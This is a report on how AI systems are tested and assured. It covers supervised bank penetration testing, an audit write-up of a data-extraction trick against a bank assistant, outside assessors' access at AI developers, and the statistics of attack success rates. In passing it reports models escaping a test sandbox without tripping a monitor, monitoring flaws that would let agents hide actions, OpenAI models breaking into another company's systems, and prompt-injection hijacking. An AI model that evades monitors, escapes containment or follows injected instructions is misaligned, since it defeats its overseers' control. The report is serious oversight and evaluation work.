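| ISAE 3000, limited assurance | The accountant found no sign of a material error | Whether deeper checks would have found one |
| ISAE 3000, reasonable assurance | The accountant has enough evidence to support the statement | Whether the result is good enough, unless the criteria set a limit |
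| Model validation | Independent experts judged the model fit for its purpose | How it responds to a deliberate attack, unless they tested that |

### Supervised penetration tests in finance

Finance has gone furthest in turning test attacks into reports that supervisors can use. In threat-led penetration testing, specialists study the attackers most likely to target an institution, then imitate them against its live systems without warning most of its staff. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires institutions that the authorities choose to undergo this testing, normally at least once every three years. Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 contains the detailed rules, including a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack.

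A small control team inside the institution manages the test. The defenders, known as the blue team, learn about it only when the attack is over. The documents then follow in a fixed order:

| Document | Who writes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team test report | The testers | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack | The control team, the defenders and the authority's test managers |
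| Blue team test report | The defenders | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack | The control team, the testers and the test managers |
| Summary report | The institution | Within 8 weeks of the authority confirming that both team reports are complete | The authority, which has to approve it; the institution's supervisor |
| Remediation plan | The institution | Within the same 8 weeks | The authority and the institution's supervisor |
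| Attestation | The authority | After it has received the other documents | The institution, its supervisor and other authorities that rely on the test |

The blue team's report is the most useful addition for anyone testing AI. It records which of the attackers' actions the defenders noticed and how the defenders responded. The two teams also replay the attack together, which can reveal why an alarm failed or why nobody acted on one that worked. The bank's test of its assistant included no defenders, so it measured resistance to attack but not the rest of resilience.

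For each weakness, the remediation plan gives the root cause, the proposed fix, its priority and expected completion date, the people responsible, and the risk of leaving the weakness unfixed. An AI team could use this list with few changes.

The authority uses the attestation to confirm that the institution carried out the test according to the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the result without demanding another test. Directors may easily misread the attestation, because an institution can receive one even if the testers broke into everything they tried. To learn what happened in the test, directors need the summary and the remediation plan. DORA separately requires senior technology staff to report to the management body at least once a year on the lessons from tests and incidents.

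The timetable is slow for AI. The summary can arrive 18 weeks after the attack ends, or later if the authority takes time to check the team reports. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, or just under 16 weeks, so the institution's supplier could replace the model before the authority reads about its weaknesses.

### What the British tests have found

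The UK runs a similar programme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises findings from 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial firms. Testers got in through unpatched or badly configured systems, weak passwords and helpdesks that did not properly check who was calling. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Several firms had tuned their monitoring too poorly to catch the attack early.

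The firms also rated their own use of threat intelligence (information about likely attackers), and their average scores were above target in every area. These ratings don't cover passwords or software updates, so they don't directly contradict the test results. Still, the contrast is a good reason for boards to ask for test attacks as well as self-assessments.

None of the published findings concerns an attack on a firm's own AI system. The document mentions AI mainly as a tool for attackers, for example to write more convincing phishing messages. RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* (2026) summarises a later joint statement by the UK authorities, which also deals with defending firms against attackers who use advanced AI. CBEST therefore offers a method for testing AI systems, but no results from such tests have been published so far.

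Under DORA, the test covers live systems that support an institution's critical or important functions, so testers could include an AI system that supports one without any change to the rules. An AI system that approves payments would probably qualify, but a chatbot that reads out balances might not, even though it could leak thousands of customers' balances.

The Bank of England's advice on repairs also applies directly to AI. The Bank wants risk managers and internal auditors to oversee repairs, and firms to check that a repair works and has reduced their exposure, rather than just recording that someone installed it. It also urges firms to change testing companies between assessments, because different testers use different methods.

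### One weakness as an audit finding

Auditors treat a finding as a gap between what should be true and what they observed. They usually record the standard that applies (the criterion), what they found (the condition), the cause, the effect and the action that management has agreed to take. For attacks on AI, the entry also needs a retest. The bank could write up the more successful of the two tricks like this, with invented details:

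| Part | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | No more than 1 in 1,000 attempts may extract another customer's details |
| Condition | On 14 January 2027, one trick worked in 52 of 4,000 attempts on release 4.2, or 13 in 1,000 |
| Cause | The assistant can open any customer's record, and only its written instructions limit it to the customer who has logged in |
| Effect | Anyone with an ordinary login could read other people's balances and use them to commit fraud |
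| Action | The head of digital banking will restrict the assistant's database access to the logged-in customer before launch |
| Retest | Testers who did not build the repair will repeat the 52 successful prompts and make 3,000 new attempts; if any succeeds, the finding stays open |

The criterion here is the limit the bank set before launch. If the bank did not set one, the auditors should report that first.

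The cause is harder to establish for AI than for most audit subjects, because there may be no one who knows why the trick worked. But auditors can still ask why fooling the model was enough to reach the data. In this example, the answer points to a repair outside the model, and ordinary software tests can check most of that repair. The assistant would still be easy to fool, so the bank should keep a separate entry open for that weakness.

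Repeating the 52 old prompts would show only that those exact wordings no longer work. If 3,000 new attempts all failed, the bank could be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate was below 1 in 1,000. The testers would have to justify the assumptions that the attempts were independent and as good as a real fraudster's.

### Certified but easy to attack

An organisation can pass an audit and still be easy to attack. Singh (2026) makes this objection in *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, published in the *ISACA Journal*, a publication for IT auditors. In his example, a company buys an AI assistant from a vendor that holds the right compliance certificates. The security team tries some test prompts and sees nothing wrong. Weeks later, an employee gets the assistant to reveal its entire system prompt in a casual conversation. The example is an illustration, so it can't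 show how often certified systems fail in this way. But it is plausible, because a vendor can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report without proving that its assistant can resist such a conversation.

Several good reviews can also miss the same weakness. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with a military robot. Penetration testers look for familiar software flaws, while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, but nobody checks whether a deceptive image could make it move dangerously. The bank could make the same mistake if its penetration testers examined the login page, its validators examined the loan model and each group assumed that the other had covered the assistant.

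Supporters of existing assurance reply that auditors can test whether controls work, and often do. A SOC 2 Type 2 report requires such tests, and the OCC's examiners may look for similar evidence. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how the organisation words the control. Suppose the bank's control is that it red-teams the assistant before every release. An auditor can confirm this from the dates of the tests, even if a beginner spent only an hour on each one. If the control is that no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts may succeed, the auditor has to examine the results and the quality of the attacks.

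Ordinary audit samples are also too small for this job. Auditors often check about 25 instances of a control that operates many times a day. If they picked 25 of the bank's 4,000 attempts at random, they would have about a 69 per cent chance of missing every successful one. Such samples work for a control that either operates or doesn't, such as a manager's signature on a payment. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so auditors need specialists who will do the same.

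Finally, the usefulness of supervised tests depends on what supervisors can do with the results. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, is asking how its technology examinations should adapt to threats from advanced AI. It also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers. If examiners have less power to demand repairs, the bank's own auditors and board must do more to ensure that repairs are made.

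## The view that outsiders should check and publish the evidence

Auditors and supervisors can check a company's account of its AI system, but they seldom publish what they saw. Advocates of outside assessment want independent specialists to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions, even when the company would prefer different wording.

### Why the company's own account may not be enough

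A company that reports on itself chooses the tests, the wording and the omissions, so it can mislead readers without writing anything false. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

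A director who read "not yet" would probably have imagined a bigger margin, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had seen only the public version of the report could not have made that criticism with any confidence.

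There is also a scientific reason to publish evidence as well as verdicts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score may show only that the model learned during training to do well on the test. An accountant can check a financial statement against agreed criteria, but no such criteria exist yet for this kind of AI risk. Cotra doubts that anyone can develop them while relying on judgements that other researchers can't inspect.

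Outsiders can study a company's published promises without special access. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. But a framework describes what a company has committed to do, and checking whether it keeps those commitments requires access to the company.

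Outsiders can also get things wrong, especially when they have little time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A report from outsiders should therefore state how many days they had and how they worked.

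### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' technical architecture.

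Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Other assessors get weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

1. Assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
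3. They have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit whose virology test exposed a difference between two OpenAI models, is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic told Reuters it reserves the right to approve reports from new assessors while they learn how its models work. That may be reasonable, but the public can't tell how many reports a company has declined to approve. A favourable report from a first-tier assessor is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from METR.

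### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports |
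| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | An assessment of that run; a second, on monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | One report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
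| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's internal models | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An assessor can't force a company to open its files, but if it publishes the refusals, readers can at least see where to be suspicious.

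The rules on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview. If someone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the US public radio network NPR, which produced the report, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help assessors find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

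Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects readers from gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of testimony most likely to embarrass it.

thezvi welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He quotes three safety researchers whom the company had recently dismissed and who think the terms make it easy to hide things. They may hold a grievance, but they had also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how such access operates in practice.

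Like a Model Report, these assessments cover the developer's models, not the bank's assistant. The bank has to bring in its own outside testers to learn whether the assistant resists fraudsters, and it has to decide in advance what they can publish.

### Redactions and delays

OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Its agreement with Apollo does not allow it to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

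These terms are better for readers than those of an earlier review at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether a topic was left out because it was unimportant or because it was embarrassing.

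Even generous terms can leave the public with little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drove the speedup were commercially sensitive. He said they could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

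That is a serious reason, and it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Readers of METR's assessment can be confident that Anthropic did not write the conclusions, but they have to trust METR's reading of the evidence. Cotra's concern about opaque judgement therefore applies to outside assessors too.

### What to disclose about models in internal use

It is easier to argue about redactions when people agree on what a full account would contain. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose 15 questions about models that a developer uses for work that shapes its own research, development or core infrastructure. They include models that are also on sale to the public, because these too can do sensitive work inside the company. For each of four categories, they consider how disclosure could help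 and what harm it could do:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Benefit | Danger | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how far the models differ from public ones; their share of internal computing | Outsiders can track how fast risk may be growing | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay; give summary figures |
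| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Shows how much damage an internal accident could do | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | Publish an outline and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety measures | Monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Outsiders can find weaknesses the company missed | Could help a person or a model get past the safeguards | Redact the public version and send the rest through secure channels |
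| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Shows whether the company has prepared for known dangers | May discourage it from examining itself closely | Let outsiders keep some reviews confidential |

The paper distinguishes methods that shape how a model behaves from safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing how a company trains a model to behave well usually doesn't help an attacker, but the settings of a monitoring system are more sensitive. The bank could safely announce that it watches for unusual account lookups, but it should not publish the number of failed attempts that triggers a lockout.

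Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer everything, and choose four items that they think would help most at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do about them
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safety measures apply to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

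They propose that companies report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. They based the list on earlier research, current company practice and their own judgement. They have not tested whether it changes what regulators do or measured what it would cost.

They also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published record could count against them later. Anthropic's August report gives reason to doubt that this deterrent is enough. Its public wording was defensible, so it would be hard to penalise, but METR still thought the report understated how fast the company was speeding up. The paper acknowledges that outsiders can't confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them. Its 15 questions would work best as a list for an assessor who already has that access.

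### Three versions of one report

The usual answer to the conflict between openness and security is to write the report in layers. Charnock and colleagues propose a general public account, with redactions where necessary, and a more detailed confidential report for regulators or trusted assessors. Delaney and colleagues would put the most sensitive defences in a separate annex. The bank could divide the results of its test like this:

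| Version | Readers | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Customers, researchers, journalists | Who tested the assistant and for how long; 60 of 4,000 attempts succeeded and exposed 22 of 40 accounts; what the bank is repairing | Evidence that would help someone repeat the attack |
| Full report | The bank's supervisor and the outside assessor | The threat model, the testers' instructions, all the results, the reasoning and any disagreements | Working prompts and the exact settings of the defences |
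| Restricted annex | Named people at the supervisor and the assessor, who read it on the bank's premises | The prompts, and the settings of the filter and fraud monitoring | Customers' personal details |

An annex can keep sensitive material separate and restrict who handles it, but it should not be used to withhold evidence from the regulator. Under the EU Code, for instance, the AI Office normally receives outside evaluators' reports along with the company's own.

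The public sees only the short version of a report and can't tell whether it is faithful to the full version, so someone has to read both and report the differences. METR did this for Anthropic's August report, and its comparison was arguably more useful to the public than another set of test scores would have been. The bank could ask its assessor for one signed sentence stating whether the public summary fairly represents the full results.

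### What a redaction notice should say

METR's reports usually open with a short redaction statement. The simplest is in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR states there that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment of Anthropic needed a longer notice, with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. In its March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) also judged the scope of the company's redactions and whether the stated reasons for them were convincing.

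From these examples and Transluce's terms, a useful notice would cover:

- who had the right to remove text, and whether they used it
- what kind of information is missing, and from which parts
- the company's reason, and whether the assessor agrees with it
- which conclusions depend on the missing evidence
- what the assessor asked to see and did not get
- who holds the complete text

The bank's notice could be three sentences long. "The bank removed the wording of the successful prompts and the settings of its fraud monitoring, because a criminal could use them. We read both and agree with the removal, but our conclusion about the monitoring depends partly on those settings, so readers can't check it. The bank's supervisor has the complete text."

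The fourth item is the most important and the easiest to leave out. Readers can't tell by looking at a redaction whether it hides a supplier's name, which may not matter, or the only test of a safeguard, without which the claim about that safeguard is unsupported.

### Leaks and security

Every outsider with access gives thieves one more person or computer to target. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses to access public models and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident, but failed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it counts both as near misses. An assessor that works with several leading developers is an attractive target because a single break-in could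 expose secrets from all of them.

Developers also fear that assessors could carry trade secrets to a rival. The Indian Express reports that the companies have discussed having their own employees watch the assessors work, and barring assessors embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's published rules include cooling-off periods.

Assessors can reduce these risks by leaving the material with the developer. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that stayed in the building. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. If assessors use the developer's hardware, giving six more people access adds little to the risk from employees who already have it.

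But security rules can weaken an assessment. An employee may be less frank with an assessor while a colleague from the company is listening. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, which would help. A ban on assessors working at two developers also makes the developers harder to compare. Developers could deal with this by limiting what each assessor takes away instead of where they work.

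### Depending on the company's goodwill

No law that applies to OpenAI or Anthropic gives METR the right to enter their offices. The companies choose their assessors, and an assessor who is too critical may not be invited back. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, recalls outside assessors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access even after Altman had promised much more.

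Money can make the dependence worse. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. The work includes red teaming and tests of safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it expects that the two companies will each invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. With that much at stake, Accenture would find it expensive to fall out with Anthropic.

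An assessor that takes no payment from a developer can still need the developer's cooperation to do its job. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and workspace. METR is funded by donations and recently secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. It takes no fees from developers, but they give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

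The best evidence that assessors can be critical anyway is what METR published on 5 November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. METR said the company's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Few paid consultants would have published that criticism just before a share sale. This is only one case, though, and the public cannot see which findings an assessor softened or never pursued.

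Publishing the terms of access helps protect assessors, because a company that cuts off a critical assessor then has to do so in public. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and considers this essential to the pilot. A fixed term that the company cannot end early, or funding that it does not control, would protect assessors better.

### Helping attackers

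A detailed account of a weakness can show attackers what to try, so there is a stronger objection to publishing evidence about safeguards than to publishing only a conclusion about them. Established security practice partly addresses this by having researchers tell the company first and publish after it has had time to make repairs. METR and Redwood finished their exercise at OpenAI on 11 August and published their summary on 22 October. OpenAI told them that by then it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using. But they had not checked the repairs, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the weaknesses were fixed.

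Many AI weaknesses have no known fix, so a rule that forbids publication until a weakness is repaired could keep them secret indefinitely. For these weaknesses, the assessor could publish the general type, how often attacks succeeded and what the company is doing to contain the problem, and leave the working prompts in the restricted annex. A time limit on any delay would also stop a company from using an unfinished repair to postpone bad news.

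In Transluce's agreement, this caution extends to a ban on publishing any results about models that only OpenAI uses, although these may be more capable than any on the market. The public will learn about the released models, but for the others it must rely on the directors who receive the unredacted findings to act on them.

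## Whether attack results can be compared and added up

Outside testers' results can seem impossible to reconcile with the company's own. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used material from outside its sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its tests, a pre-release version of the same model got out of a simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report.

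Both figures can be correct. Anthropic counted how often the model went outside the sandbox while working on some other task. AISI told the model to get out, switched off the model's safeguards and used a weakly protected sandbox. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its written reasoning. AISI also left out the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. If those runs count as failures, the 45 per cent figure falls to about 16 per cent.

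### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain when two attack success rates are comparable. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. To define that probability, the threat model has to specify the success criteria, the attack goals, the conditions and how often attackers pursue each goal. If two tests differ in any of these, they may be estimating different probabilities, even though both reports call the result an attack success rate.

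Two attack results can be compared fairly if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately. In the paper's example of a medical trial, comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be unfair, however many patients took part. Likewise, more attack attempts make a success rate more precise, but they don't make it comparable with a rate that measures something different.

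All six authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI systems and has an interest in how people read these tests, but anyone can check their arithmetic. They limit their argument to tests meant to produce a measurement. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the bank can restrict its assistant's database access without knowing exactly how often the attack succeeds. The bank needs a valid comparison only when someone tells the board that one assistant is safer than another, or that a repair has halved the risk.

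### Repeated attempts

Testers can raise a success rate by making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If an assistant is exactly at the bank's limit of 1 success in 1,000 attempts, a fraudster whose software makes 1,000 attempts also has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

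Published comparisons sometimes mix the two ways of counting. Huang and colleagues, whose work Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, reported that their attack method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests, against 31 per cent for a rival. But they gave their own method 392 tries at each request and the rival only one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

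Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of the first figure came from repetition. They put 100 harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 under 49 combinations of settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and collected 49 answers to each request under each combination. About 20 per cent of individual answers complied at all but the most random settings. The share of requests that got at least one compliant answer in 49 rose as the settings became more random.

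The average did not show this because randomness had opposite effects on different requests. It made many less likely to succeed, but gave others that had almost never worked a small chance on each try, which became substantial over 49 tries. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. The experiment suggests that most of the increase came from combining random settings with a generous way of counting. Llama 2 is several models out of date, but the same counting problem applies to any model whose answers vary.

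Repetition can also make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. On another set of 160 requests, making each request 50 times, with the model set to give very random answers, worked at least once for 83 per cent of them. The best of 17 purpose-built methods that Chu and colleagues had tried on the same model reached 88 per cent, and most of the others stayed below 60 per cent. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. Still, anyone who uses a success rate to sell an attack tool should show that the tool works better than repeating the same request.

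*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as successful only if every attempt works, because it measures how dependable an attack is. Under that rule, the success rate falls as attempts increase. For an attack that works half the time, five attempts give a success rate of 97 per cent if one success is enough and 3 per cent if all five must succeed.

### Uneven goals

The 63 per cent figure assumes that every goal is equally hard. If half the goals instead have a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt and the other half are impossible, the average is still 1 per cent, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on each goal will achieve only about 43 per cent of them. More attempts can never raise that share above 50 per cent.

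The bank's results show this pattern. If each attempt had a 1.5 per cent chance of success on every account, 100 attempts on each of the 40 accounts should have opened about 31. The testers opened 22, so some accounts were probably harder to open than others. The bank should find out why, because whatever protected the 18 unopened accounts might also protect the rest.

Real tests also show that some cases are easier to attack than others. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that hidden instructions hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases on a single attempt and 2.0 per cent across 15 attempts. If all cases had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been about 3 per cent. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, when CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,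 repeated its attacks on AI agents, its average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. Two attempts would have been enough to pass 80 per cent if all the tasks had been equally easy to attack. CAISI therefore advises looking at the results for each task as well as the average.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a way to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve, by estimating how much the chance of success varies between goals. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of goals the attacker has not achieved shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α is smaller when more of the goals are close to impossible. With an α of 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts would leave a tenth as many goals unachieved. The formula assumes that no goal is impossible, which is hard to check because 100 failed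 attempts can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a chance of 1 in 100,000. The method also needs results for each goal, which a report with a single overall rate doesn't provide.

### Clean results and mistaken judges

A test with no successes, like the one the bank hopes for in its retest, only puts an upper limit on the success rate. At a true rate of 1 per cent, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300), so 300 failures rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still get in at least once more often than not.

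The attempts also have to differ from one another. If the 300 prompts were rewordings of ten tricks, and each trick either works or doesn't, the test is closer to ten attempts than to 300. Even if all ten fail, about a quarter of such tricks could still work.

The judge's mistakes can affect the reported success rate more than chance does. Suppose 2 per cent of attacks really succeed, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the successes but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the failures. The reported success rate will be 0.9 × 2 per cent plus 0.03 × 98 per cent, or about 4.7 per cent. More than half of the reported successes are false alarms, because far more attacks fail than succeed.

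Testers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for results that an AI model has graded. For attacks, the corrected success rate is the reported rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, (4.7 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3) brings the result back to 2 per cent.

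Testers have to estimate the error rates from a sample that people have checked by hand, and small mistakes in the estimates have a large effect on the corrected result. A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would give a corrected result of about 3.1 per cent, while a rate of 4 per cent would give about 0.9 per cent. If testers checked 200 failures and found six false alarms, they could not tell these two rates apart, because that finding fits any false-alarm rate from about 1 to 6 per cent.

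When successes are rare, it is simpler to have a person read every reply that the judge flags, as the bank did. This removes the false alarms but does not find successes that the judge missed. The bank's reviewer also read 200 replies that the script had not flagged. Even if none of them contained account details, up to 1.5 per cent of all the unflagged replies could be successes. That would be nearly 60 more, about as many as the testers found, so the true rate could be almost 3 per cent.

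Comparisons can also be unfair when the same judge scores both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that their attack worked on 24 per cent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 per cent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a judge with fixed rules, but on 64 and 36 per cent when ChatGPT was the judge.

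Attack success rates can be misleading when the test requests are poorly chosen. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 per cent for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and judged that an answer would clearly have broken the rules for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high rate on that test is therefore weak evidence about safety.

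### Fixed attacks and determined attackers

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks, which is cheap to run and easy to repeat. But the attacks usually come from earlier research, where they worked against older systems, and developers have had time to block them. They also don't change in response to the system being tested, as a real attacker's would, so these tests mainly show whether the developer has dealt with known attacks.

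*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Against two of them, attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. People in an online competition with over 500 participants succeeded in every scenario they were given, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

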